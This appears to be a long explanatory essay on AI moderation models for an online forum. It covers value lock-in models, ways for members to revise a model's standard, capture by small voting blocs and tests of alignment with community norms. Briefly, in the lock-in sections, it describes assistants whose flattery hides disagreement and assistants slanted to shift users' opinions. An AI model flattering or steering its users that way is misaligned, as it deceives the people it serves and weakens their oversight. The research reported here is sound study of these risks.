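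Jigsaw also retrained Perspective over time, without version numbers or a public list of changes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, by Hartmann and colleagues, describes a case in which researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing whether language models produce toxic continuations. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Researchers who kept the old labels were still using the earlier standard, and those who queried the live service couldn't tell when its standard had changed.

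Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw won't help users migrate. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among people who run forums on the Discourse software, users suggest switching to general language models. A forum that does so can write its own standard in a prompt, but the prompt can go out of date, and the model's provider can change the model. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Those scores will remain a fixed standard, and the researchers recommend them only for historical comparison.

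Perspective is also an example of how an old standard can outlast the tool that applied it. Developers have used it to filter "toxic" text out of language models' training data, and then to grade the resulting models. If the filter removes too much African-American English, a model learns less of it, and grading with the same biased tool won't detect the loss. The evidence that this loop entrenches errors is mostly qualitative, and it concerns lock-in among AI systems, since speakers of the dialect still use it.

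### A mathematical model of lag

Lock-in requires that the model influence people, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, calculate what would follow if it did. All three work at Google DeepMind. They imagine a person whose personal assistant learns her values while also influencing them. In the simplest version,

V′ = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M′ = λ(V − M)

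V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in present conditions. V′ and M′ are how much V and M change at each step. The constant α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, w is how quickly she learns from her own experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her values. The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge it is a kind of influence.

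On the forum, V could be how acceptable members find pictures of film boxes, M the standard the moderation model applies, and E the standard that would suit the forum now that film is scarce. Members learn about the shortage when the shop where they buy film runs out.

Suppose E moves steadily at speed v. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each a constant distance behind. Since M′ = v, the second equation gives V − M = v/λ. Substituting that into the first gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), and so

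E − V = v(1 + α/λ) / w

This matches the size of the lag in the paper's Equation 16, which is v(α + λ)/(λw). The results below use v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the defaults in the paper's simulations.

| Assistant | Lag in values | Lag in time |
|---|---|---|
| No influence (α = 0) | 0.04 | 20 steps |
| Updates quickly (λ = 0.1) | 0.08 | 40 steps |
| Updates slowly (λ = 0.01) | 0.44 | 220 steps |
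| Never updates (λ = 0) | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If each step is a day, a user with the slow assistant stays about seven months behind, compared with 20 days without an assistant. If the assistant never updates, M stays fixed. The user then moves at only w/(α + w) of E's speed, or a third in this example, so the gap keeps widening.

The table assumes that norms keep moving in one direction. In the paper's simulations, they move in random steps of 0.002, many of which cancel out. For a single user, the same equations give typical (root-mean-square) gaps of only about 0.006 without influence, 0.008 with the fast assistant and 0.018 with the slow one. The slow assistant roughly triples the gap here but makes it eleven times as large under steady drift, so lock-in is a much bigger worry for long trends than for passing fashions.

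The model also suggests why people might not notice. Tomašev and colleagues assume that a person uses an assistant with probability exp(−γ(V − M)²), where γ = 5, so use falls as the two disagree more. The slow assistant is only 0.2 behind its user, so she still uses it about 82% of the time, even though her own values are 0.44 behind E. The researchers call this a trust trap. If the assistant's flattery hides half of the penalty for disagreement, use rises to 90%. The forum's moderators could fall into the same trap if they treated a lack of complaints as evidence that the model was up to date.

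### Sudden changes

Some norms change abruptly. To simulate this, Tomašev and colleagues moved E by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until users' average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Utility depends on how close users' own values and their assistants' values are to E. Recovery took longer when the assistant's pull was stronger, and longest when a strong pull (α above 0.25) was combined with an old picture of the user (λ below 0.1). Faster updating removed much of the delay.

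In a separate run of 150 steps, the researchers moved E by 1.5 at step 30. Users under a weak pull (α = 0.1) were soon close to E again. Users under a strong pull (α = 0.5) were still far from E at the end and still using their assistants. The researchers describe these users as trapped.

That word is too strong, because an appendix to the paper proves that the effects of any shock die away as long as all the parameters are positive. With λ and w at their default values, half of the gap closes in about 14 steps without any pull, 25 steps at α = 0.1 and 80 steps at α = 0.5. When the run ends, 120 steps after the shock, the strongly influenced users should still have about 37% of the gap left, and it would have kept shrinking. In these equations, the gap after a single shock is permanent only if the assistant never updates. A slow recovery can still do harm, particularly if the norm moves again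 before the recovery is complete.

### When members make the norm

So far E has moved regardless of what anyone thinks. That suits a film shortage, but members largely create a forum's norms themselves. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add a version in which E also moves towards the average user's values at a rate κ. If outside events alone would move E at speed v, everything now moves at

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

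With κ = 0.05 and the other values as before, the speed is 0.001 without the assistant's influence, 0.00067 with the fast assistant and 0.00017 with the slow one. The slow assistant cuts the speed of change to a sixth. This is lock-in as defined above, because the norm itself slows down. The researchers call it "double stagnation".

Even with the slow assistant, the gap between E and members' values has fallen from 0.44 to 0.037, because both have nearly stopped changing. A builder who checked only whether the model, the members and the norm agreed would find little wrong. She would also have to check how quickly the norm was changing, and whether it had slowed after the forum adopted the model.

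In another version, every assistant also has a fixed standard from its developer. This matters because many communities will build on the same few models. Suppose one group's best values are at +1, another's are at −1, the developer's standard is at 0, and each assistant weighs its user and its developer equally. With the same α and w, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them even if their members never meet.

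### How well the equations fit a forum

Tomašev and colleagues had personal assistants in mind, whereas the forum has one moderation model for everybody. The average member still follows the same two equations if the shared model learns from the average member and pulls all members equally. Copying between members doesn't change the average lag, provided they all face the same conditions.

A bigger problem is that nobody has measured the pull, α, for deletions. An assistant influences its user through conversation, while a moderation model influences members mostly by deleting posts. For deletions, α could be close to zero, or could even be negative if members resented them and became fonder of box pictures. The equations leave out that backlash. They also keep the pull constant however little people use the assistant, so they probably overstate its influence on people who have stopped using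 it.

The hardest assumption to accept is that E exists at all. It makes some sense for box pictures, because film really is scarce or plentiful. But chatbot captions divide members by what they value, so there may be no single standard that the forum ought to be moving towards. The researchers propose an assistant that weakens its pull when its user falls behind E. This would require locating E, and they concede that in practice the assistant would have to rely on indirect signs.

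### Reasons to keep a standard stable

A community can also change for the worse. If the members who dislike sarcasm towards beginners leave, a model that follows the remaining members will become more tolerant of it, while a frozen model will keep to the old standard. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that attachment to older values might protect people during an erosion of human rights. Their equations treat such an erosion the same as a film shortage, because they count any distance from E as a loss.

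Lag also does little harm when norms hardly move. The researchers say that strong personalisation provides consistency in a static or very slowly changing environment. If v were 0.0001, even the slow assistant would leave its user only 0.022 behind. But the equations don't include the benefit of consistency. In them, a stronger pull increases the total error at any steady speed of change, however low, so the best pull is always none. A proper case for stability has to count benefits that the model omits, such as a newcomer's ability to predict what the forum will delete.

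A model that updates quickly is also easier to mislead. Suppose pranksters flood the forum for one step and shift its apparent values by a full unit. With λ = 0.9 the model moves 0.9 units towards the prank, and with λ = 0.1 it moves only 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updating may make a system swing back and forth. The forum could reasonably keep its ban on insults steady for years but review "low-effort" every few months, since members have much better reasons to change their minds about the second.

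### Evidence that models influence people

The calculations matter only if people move towards a model's output. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and also their answers to a survey afterwards. But the researchers slanted the assistant deliberately, and the study measured individual opinions on one topic rather than what a group expects of its members.

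Models may also change how people talk. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some may have been reading scripts that a chatbot helped write.

Neither result shows that a model keeps people from changing. The spread of "delve" was itself a change, and the slanted assistant moved people towards whichever side the researchers had chosen. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's existing belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. A model's influence produces lock-in only when the model's position is old, or when it repeats people's existing views back to them.

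The second possibility is the subject of Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They imagine a group of users and one language model estimating an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements of her own and also consults the model, which has pooled everybody's beliefs. She treats its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains her own view, so she counts that view twice. The model then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to others. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

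number of users × model's trust in each user × each user's trust in the model > 1

Trust of 1 means accepting another's belief at its stated reliability, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. With the forum's 4,000 members, about 0.016 would be enough, although the researchers point out that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

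This lock-in is more lasting than the slow recovery in Tomašev and colleagues' model, where users always give new experience the same weight and so eventually catch up. Here, users' confidence grows so fast that new experience stops mattering. Which description better fits a real community depends on whether members still notice that the shops are empty after hearing many times from the AI model what everybody thinks.

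To see how this might happen in language, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small GPT model hold opinions on a topic and repeatedly consult another copy, which summarised the whole group's views. On one topic, the copies started in two camps but held almost the same opinion after 200 rounds. The set-up made this convergence likely, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the summary.

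The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. The diversity of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out, and stayed lower. In some cases, though, it rose over time. A new version may also attract different users or encourage different tasks, so the drops suggest but don't establish that the model narrowed people's views.

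The photography forum could check its own surveys for signs of lock-in. Seven voters in ten would now keep the picture of the film box. If they guess that only three in ten would, and that guess stays the same across surveys while private support grows, the model's deletions may be misleading them. The moderators could leave up a random half of the box posts that the model would delete and see how members respond. If most replies are from people asking which shop it was, the model is out of date.

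## Letting the community revise the model

Once members' replies show that the forum's model is out of date about film boxes, somebody has to change it. A model is *revisable* if members can inspect its standard, dispute it, change it, and restore an earlier version when a change goes wrong. How easily they can do this depends on whether the builder keeps the standard in a trained classifier, a policy prompt, a library of decided cases, or a panel of models that imitate individual members.

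### Four ways to hold the standard

A classifier's standard is stored in numbers set by training, so members can't read it. To change the standard on film boxes, the moderators would have to relabel the old box posts and collect new ones, and the builder would then retrain the model. Retraining usually takes thousands of examples, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The forum deletes only about 50 low-effort posts a month, and few of them show boxes, so gathering enough examples of the new standard could take a long time. The builder can check for side effects by running the old and new versions on the same posts, but if the new version starts deleting pictures of cameras, she will struggle to find out which labels caused it.

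Changing a policy prompt doesn't require retraining the model. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that anyone may download and run. Each model takes a written policy and a post, and produces a decision and its reasoning. According to TechInformed, the smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI designed the larger one for a single 80 GB data-centre card. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what breaks the policy and what doesn't, and a few short examples near the boundary. Early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens work best, which is about a page of text. A moderator who can't code could edit that in minutes, and the model would apply the new text to the next post.

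OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Neither limit matters much to a forum with 1,000 posts a month and few labels. It matters more that the model follows the policy as written. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models 1,000 conversations with long policies and asking them to list every rule each conversation broke.

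| Model | Exact lists when rules were independent | Exact lists when rules had exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a general model | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 38.6% | 2.0% |

These scores understate how well the models judge single rules, because one mistake makes a whole list count as wrong. The simpler policies had about 16 rules and the more complex ones about 29. A rough calculation from the paper's other figures suggests that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4% of rules in both cases, so most of its drop may come from the longer lists. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the error rate rose from about 7% to at least 11%, so the exceptions and conditions probably made the rules harder for it to judge. It got 42.3% of lists exactly right on the complex policies when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context. The forum should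 keep its policy short, ask the model about one rule at a time, and supply the relevant context.

Newer models for this job also make mistakes. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a small model with four billion parameters, asked to judge whether conversations complied with user-written policies, was 89.3% accurate on one test and 71.8% accurate on another.

Instead of writing a general text, the builder could also have the model consult past decisions. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, did this in three steps. Software finds the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each case as a precedent or as inapplicable, and the decisions in the chosen precedents determine the result. They tested the method on removals in three subreddits and on toxicity ratings by two groups of people. In four of the five groups, it matched the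 known answers significantly more often than written rules did. The improvement was 16 to 23 percentage points when people chose the precedents and 21 to 33 when a language model did.

In those four groups, the precedents helped only when they were binding. When people saw the same 15 cases but could decide as they liked, the groups did no better than with written rules. On r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, binding precedents brought no significant gain, but using the cases as non-binding examples added 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect that the subreddit's leniency about ambiguous posts explains the difference.

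For moderation, the known answers were the moderators' own past decisions, which favours a method that copies them. But copying past decisions is what has gone wrong with the film boxes. If the 15 nearest cases include 14 old deletions and one new decision to keep a box, the old ones will probably outweigh the new one, so the moderators would have to mark those 14 as overruled. That takes a few minutes and no technical skill, and they can check for side effects by rerunning other posts that relied on the overruled cases.

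An older design models the people instead of the rule. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 participants. The researchers trained a model on these ratings to predict how each participant would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the system then specifies what kind of person should fill each seat on a jury of, say, twelve. The software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, and reports the median jury's verdict.

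When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The model's predictions of individuals' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicted one rating for everyone.

Changing who sits on the jury takes moments and requires no new labels. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, so members could see how much the decision depends on who is chosen. But the jurors are modelled on people's old opinions. Nearly everyone on the forum used to dislike pictures of boxes, so any jury built from last year's votes would still delete them. On chatbot captions, whoever chooses the jury more or less decides the outcome.

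| Where the standard is | What one revision costs | Who can make it | How to check for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | New labels and retraining | Someone who can train models | Run both versions on the same posts |
| Policy prompt | A few minutes of editing, then tests | Anyone with permission to edit the text | Rerun saved cases and recent posts |
| Library of cases | A new decision, and a mark on each case it overrules | Anyone with authority to decide cases | Rerun posts that relied on the overruled cases |
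| Modelled panel | A change of seats, or new labels if opinions have changed | Whoever assigns the seats | Compare the verdicts of different panels |

A policy prompt is the natural choice for the film boxes because members can state the change in a sentence. But when an edit takes two minutes, the forum needs a way to decide which edits to accept.

### Botender's route from proposal to live bot

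Botender (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that lets members of a Discord server, a group chat space, design a shared bot together. It adapts PolicyCraft's case-based method so that software generates most of the cases. A change to the bot goes through five steps.

1. A member proposes a task for the bot. She writes a *trigger*, which describes when the bot should act, and an *action*, which describes what it should do. One group made its bot respond to angry language like an old cowboy calming his horse.
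2. The software searches her text for phrases that are ambiguous, too narrow, or likely to affect the community in ways she didn't intend. For each such phrase it invents a message that should expose the problem and runs the bot on it. It discards cases that don't show the problem and presents five of the rest. For the cowboy, a good case might be someone swearing happily after winning a game.
3. Members mark each of the bot's answers as good or bad, discuss them in a linked thread, and edit the text. An editor must vote on at least one case before saving.
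4. Whenever someone tests an edit, the software reruns all the saved cases, so members can see whether it has undone an earlier fix.
5. Once three members have voted for the proposal, anyone working on it can put it into effect. The proposal page keeps a history of edits, and members can reverse them.

To test the generated cases, Kuo and colleagues showed 90 people with experience of online communities two sets of five cases for the same bot. One set came from Botender, and the other from software that wrote relevant cases without trying to expose problems. Most participants said that Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the bot's instructions. They rated Botender's cases 4.1 on average for how far they revealed such improvements, compared with 3.5 for the others. For whether people might disagree about the bot's answer, the averages were 3.9 and 3.2. The disagreement ratings are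 only predictions, because the study didn't check whether members of a real community would disagree.

The researchers then recruited 31 people from six Discord servers, including a band's fan community and a student group that runs hackathons. Over five days, the groups made 137 proposals, saved 800 cases and deployed 69 tasks. Participants said that 59% of their edits responded to particular cases and 37% to general concerns. On average, they rated the statement that the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture 6.1 out of 7. One group became reluctant to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing how dismissive its answers were. Another approved a task that mentioned religion because the cases showed that the bot handled the subject properly.

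These results are encouraging, but the study's design made participants likely to be active. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks. The software generated 95% of the 800 cases, but it saved a generated case whenever someone voted on it, and editors had to vote before saving their work. The study also had no comparison group that designed bots without Botender.

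The bots were also much simpler than a moderator, since they answered one message at a time with one reply and couldn't delete anything. Botender didn't test for conflicts between tasks, though participants wanted it to. No group had more than six participants, even on the largest server, which had 429 members. All but one of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender, and the exception was an administrator who thought he should be able to remove a task without other people's votes.

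### Community Models and the power to block

Three upvotes show that a few people want a change, but not whether members who think differently would accept it. *Community Models*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, describes a procedure designed to check for that wider acceptance. Members propose principles for a model and vote on one another's proposals in pol.is, an online polling tool. Software then finds groups of people who tend to vote alike and accepts only principles with high support in every group, so strong dissent in one group blocks a principle even if most members favour it.

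Suppose 100 forum members vote, and the software finds a group of 70 who care mostly about conversation and a group of 30 who care mostly about craft. Both groups vote on two statements about chatbot captions.

| Statement | Support among the 70 | Support among the 30 | Support overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete posts with chatbot captions | 100% | 20% | 76% |
| Posters must say if a chatbot wrote the caption | 70% | 80% | 73% |

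A simple majority vote would rank deletion first. CIP's method would reject deletion because of the group of 30, but could accept disclosure, depending on how much support the method requires. The accepted statements become a written constitution. As in constitutional AI, the model revises its drafts to follow this text, but it does so each time it answers a user's question instead of during training. Members can therefore change the constitution without retraining the model.

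CIP reports on three trials. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Nigerian influencers wanted one that would warn them about privacy and misinformation and respect the country's different religions. Second Life Project helps people who have returned from long prison sentences. Its members wanted the model to send people to a lawyer before a parole officer, because therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed that.

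All three groups finished their constitutions and got working models, but then made little use of the models. CIP attributes this to having offered personal chatbots, since anyone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can give it different instructions. It now recommends the method for systems that people can't individually control, such as a hospital's triage software. A forum's moderation model is another such system. CIP also found that people agree easily on principles like "be fair" but find it much harder to say what a model should do differently, so it suggests starting from particular failures. It gives no usage figures and doesn't report testing whether the models followed their constitutions.

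Blocking also works less well for a moderator's rules than for a chatbot's principles. If the craft group blocks "delete chatbot captions" and the conversation group blocks "keep them", the forum has no agreed rule, but the captions still arrive, so whoever chose the default decides what happens to them.

### The case against relying on a prompt

Botender and Community Models both keep the community's standard in text that a language model reads. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that such text can't give a community reliable control, however well members write it. Their three objections draw on earlier research rather than a new experiment.

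They first argue that a model may not follow the text. The *SafePyramid* results support this, particularly for policies with exceptions. Botender's saved cases would catch some failures, but only in situations that resemble a saved case.

The community's text is also part of what Neumann and colleagues call a prompt stack, in which the developer's instructions take priority over those of businesses and users. For example, a forum may permit blunt criticism of a photograph while the developer has instructed the model to discourage hurtful remarks. The developer's instruction may then override what members see as a firm rule. Neither Botender nor Community Models solves this. The forum could avoid unseen instructions and unannounced updates by running a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard itself, though the model would keep the tendencies its developer trained into it.

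The last objection concerns the effect on moderators, who use and develop their knowledge of the community when they apply a rule themselves. Neumann and colleagues expect that expertise to fade if a model takes over, and they fear that communities will begin to word their guidelines to suit the model. Moderators might also keep the prompt secret to make it harder to evade, which would prevent members from inspecting the standard.

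Botender gives members some practice, because they have to judge cases and explain their decisions to one another. But the software generates most of the cases, and a five-day study can't show whether anyone's judgement gets worse over a year. The forum's moderators could keep in practice by deciding 50 random posts a month, 5% of the total, without seeing the model's decisions. The disagreements would also show them where the model is going wrong.

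Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how a prompt changes a model's decisions, telling people about it, and letting them appeal. They also say that models should only assist people, because software can't take responsibility for a removal. The forum in the earlier example could easily follow that advice, because its model removed only 20 posts a month on its own and a moderator could confirm those in a few minutes.

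### A new rule for film boxes

A member proposes adding "Keep pictures of newly bought film" to the policy prompt. Software like Botender's generates test cases, and three of them show problems with the proposed rule. One is a picture of a single roll titled "got lucky", with no indication of where the roll came from. Another is a screenshot of an online shop with film in stock, which the rule doesn't cover because nobody has bought anything. In the third, a shop owner photographs his deliveries every morning.

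Members want to keep the screenshot but not the daily advertising. They disagree about "got lucky" until someone suggests asking the poster which shop it was. They amend the text to read: "Keep a post that tells members where they can buy film now, unless the poster is selling it. If a picture of new film doesn't say where it came from, hold the post and ask."

The words "unless the poster is selling it" are an exception. In *SafePyramid*, models often applied an exception because of one phrase, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. Members therefore add the post "I'm selling my old Pentax to pay for film. Mill Street Camera has forty rolls left." A model that reacts to the word "selling" would delete this useful post.

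The builder also tests the model on pictures of boxes under both the old and new policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar test: a model judges the same image under two policies that require different decisions, and gets credit only if both answers are right. A model that ignored the edit and always deleted boxes would get half of the answers right but earn no credit.

Members have fitted the policy's wording to cases they know, so the builder needs to test it on cases they haven't seen. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes stopping the edits and then testing the policy once on examples kept back from the members. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a further check, in which the new policy runs beside the old one on live traffic without affecting anyone. On the forum, a week of this covers about 250 posts. Suppose the two versions disagree on nine. Seven are boxes, as intended, and two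 are pictures of new cameras that mention a shop. The members then fix the wording for cameras and repeat the tests.

They then vote for a week. The forum requires a two-thirds majority with at least 60 votes in favour, and the proposal passes with 66 for and 18 against. The moderators publish an entry in the version record.

| Entry | Version 8 |
|---|---|
| Change | New rule on where to buy film |
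| Reason | Film is scarce, and members want to know who has it |
| Vote | 66 for, 18 against |
| Tests | Link to the saved cases and the week's comparison |
| Model | Name and release of the model that passed the tests |
| In force | 8 March to 8 September |
| Afterwards | Version 7 applies again unless members renew the rule |

The entry includes the model's name because a new release may apply the same policy wording differently. If the forum changes models, the builder should rerun the tests even though the policy hasn't changed.

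When the model holds or removes a post, the poster gets the sentence it applied and a link to appeal. If the poster appeals, a moderator reads the post before looking at the model's reasoning. A successful appeal restores the post and adds it to the saved cases, so that later edits don't repeat the mistake.

The moderators have also agreed that any of them can restore version 7 if, in the new rule's first month, moderators together overturn more than a fifth of the decisions they review under it. Restoring the text takes a minute, but it doesn't bring back the posts removed under version 8. The log has to record which version the model applied in each decision, so that moderators can find those posts and review them.

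The expiry date deals with the opposite problem, a rule that works but that nobody remembers to repeal. When film is plentiful again, members may find posts about where to buy it as dull as they used to find the boxes, and a model that still accepted those posts would be following an outdated norm. But members must vote again every six months while the shortage lasts, and if they are busy in September, a rule that most of them like will lapse by accident.

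### How a small group could take over

Botender's default threshold is three upvotes on every server, although communities can change it. In the study, three was half of a six-person group. On the forum, it would be fewer than one member in a thousand, and three friends could quickly change the model.

A larger vote protects less than it seems to against a group that votes together. Suppose 15 members agree to vote for allowing undisclosed chatbot captions. Another 40 members vote, 26 against and 14 in favour. The proposal passes by 29 to 26, although 65% of the voters outside the group opposed it. If the forum required a two-thirds majority, the proposal would need 52 votes in favour to overcome the 26 against, so the group would need 38 members instead of 15.

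A quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote, would also stop the 15. With a quorum of 100, a vote with 55 voters wouldn't count. But a quorum gives opponents a reason to stay away. If 70 members favour a change and 35 oppose it, it passes with exactly two-thirds. If six of the opponents stay away, only 99 people vote and the change fails. The forum's requirement of 60 votes in favour avoids this, because opponents can't reduce the number of votes in favour by staying away.

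However, that requirement would have blocked the earlier rule on low-effort posts, which 34 of 40 voters supported. If votes on the forum usually attract about 40 people, a minimum of 60 would block every change to the model, however popular. The moderators could instead invite 200 members at random. On average, fewer than one of the 15 organisers would be among them. But many of the 200 won't reply, and those who do may know little about the question.

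A week's delay between the vote and the change gives people who missed it time to object and ask for another vote. This protects the forum against a vote rushed through over a holiday, but not against a patient group. The old rule also stays in force that week, so if members post 20 pictures of boxes a month, the model will wrongly delete about five more.

The other designs can be captured too. If a library consults the 15 nearest cases, a group that gets eight nearly identical captions decided its way could control the outcome for every similar caption. Whoever assigns the seats on a modelled panel can control its decisions. Under CIP's method, members who always vote alike may be counted as a separate opinion group, and the rule that protects minorities would then let them block everyone else.

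Any moderator can restore version 7, so one who lost the vote on film boxes could undo the result the same evening, acting alone. The forum can limit this by making every restoration public and having it expire after seven days unless members confirm it.

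## Judging whether the model is aligned

Members who can change the model still need to know whether it needs changing. The forum's builder picks 200 posts she kept out of training, asks members to vote on each, and finds that the model matches the majority on 176 of them, or 88%. Either a good or a bad moderator could get that score. Five tests can help her tell which kind the model is, starting with the ones that need only the votes she already has.

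### Comparing the model with members

The builder can't interpret the model's 88% without knowing how well members do. Members guessed how many others would delete each of the 200 posts, and on average their guesses pick the right side on 180, or 90%. These guesses are a fairer comparison than members' own votes, because the model also predicts what most people think. The votes only record each member's opinion, and on average they match the majority on 170 posts, or 85%. The model scores slightly below the guesses, but with 200 posts the margin of error on its score is about 4.5 points, so it is roughly as good as a member. A model that scored 75% would have failed, because the moderators could have got better answers by asking almost any regular member.

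Several models have done well on an easier version of this test. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read in church. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for 555 such combinations of behavior and setting, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

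The participants weren't trying to predict the average, though. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness mostly reports a shared standard, so the comparison is still meaningful. But if half of a group rates something 4 and the other half rates it 6, everyone is a point away from the average, even if they all know the average is 5. The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, and people gave it 7.7. Different models tended to make similar mistakes, so a forum couldn't remove them just by polling several models. And a model's training data probably contains far more about American manners than about one forum of 4,000 people.

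### Scoring settled and contested posts separately

Of the 200 posts, 160 are settled and 40 are contested. The model matches the majority on 152 of the settled posts (95%) and 24 of the contested ones (60%), which gives a combined score of 88%. The combined score depends on the mix of posts. With 190 settled posts and 10 contested ones, the same model would have scored about 93%. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it would still combine the two kinds of post.

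The model fails on settled posts if it scores low or its mistakes form a pattern. The builder should read all eight mistakes, because wrongly deleting eight questions from newcomers would be worse than making eight unrelated mistakes.

A score of 60% on contested posts is weak evidence, since someone flipping a coin would match at least 24 of the 40 majorities about 13% of the time. A high score wouldn't show alignment either. Suppose the model had matched 38, and a typical majority was 11 of 21 voters. If the whole forum is evenly split on these posts, another 21 voters would reverse about half of the majorities, and the model's score would fall to about 20. It could have reached 38 because those votes were in its training data, or because it favoured whichever side turned out to vote. Even if 55% of all members hold one view, a model that always sides with them is taking part in the dispute,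 because the forum doesn't yet have a norm to apply. A better measure is how many of the 40 posts the model identifies as contested and leaves for discussion.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, separated easy and hard cases in this way. They took 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole and asked ten models to judge each one as many times as people had. They then measured the gap between the shares of people and of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable:

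Δ = |people's share − model's share|

The models' answers were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly split, the average gap for GPT models was about 0.34, which means the models gave their more common answer, usually "acceptable", about 84% of the time.

Some of this decline follows from the measure. A model that always sides with the majority has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. Any judge who gives the same answer every time, even a sensible person, would seem to get worse as agreement falls. The result does show that one model's repeated answers are a poor guide to how divided a community is. Russo and colleagues report that their prompting method, which gives the model a different sample of people's values each time, improved alignment by 64.3%. The method could help a model describe a dispute, but a moderator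 that used it for single decisions would be choosing a side at random.

### Testing on posts from after the training data

A model may have seen old posts, or arguments about them, during training, so the builder also needs posts published after the training data ends. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* uses dilemmas from July to December 2024, which its researchers say was after the GPT models' cut-off. These cases are new, but members judged them by much the same standard as before. To find out whether the model keeps up with changes in that standard, the builder also has to ask members to judge the old posts again.

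Six months later, members have reversed their view on 20 settled posts that the model had matched. The model still gives its old answers.

| Posts | First vote | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 152 of 160 (95%) | 132 of 160 (82.5%) |
| Contested | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All | 176 of 200 (88%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |

A claim that the model is aligned should therefore include a date. If the builder retrains the model, she should count how many of the 20 reversals it follows and how many of the other 140 settled posts it now judges differently, because it can fail by missing a change in the norm or by changing its judgment where the norm stayed the same.

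*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) found both failures when it asked six models to predict how people in 72 countries had answered the same survey question in two different years. When opinion had shifted, a model's two predictions were usually both closer to the real answers from the same year. Only 9% to 15% of these pairs had each prediction closer to the answers from its own year. When opinion had hardly changed, the models still predicted a noticeable change about a third of the time.

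Newer models have similar trouble. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on how national values had changed. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured between 45% and 68% of the movement. Six countries had turned back towards earlier values, and the models reproduced only 4 of the 24 reversals (six countries, four models).

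Daryani and colleagues also report that the models' pictures of countries are, on average, 4.5 to 7 years behind the latest survey. This is less convincing because their method counts any error as a lag. They matched each picture to the past survey it most resembled, and no survey is later than the latest one. Choosing one of a country's surveys at random would give an average lag of a little more than one survey, and the models' lag was 0.7 to 1.0 surveys.

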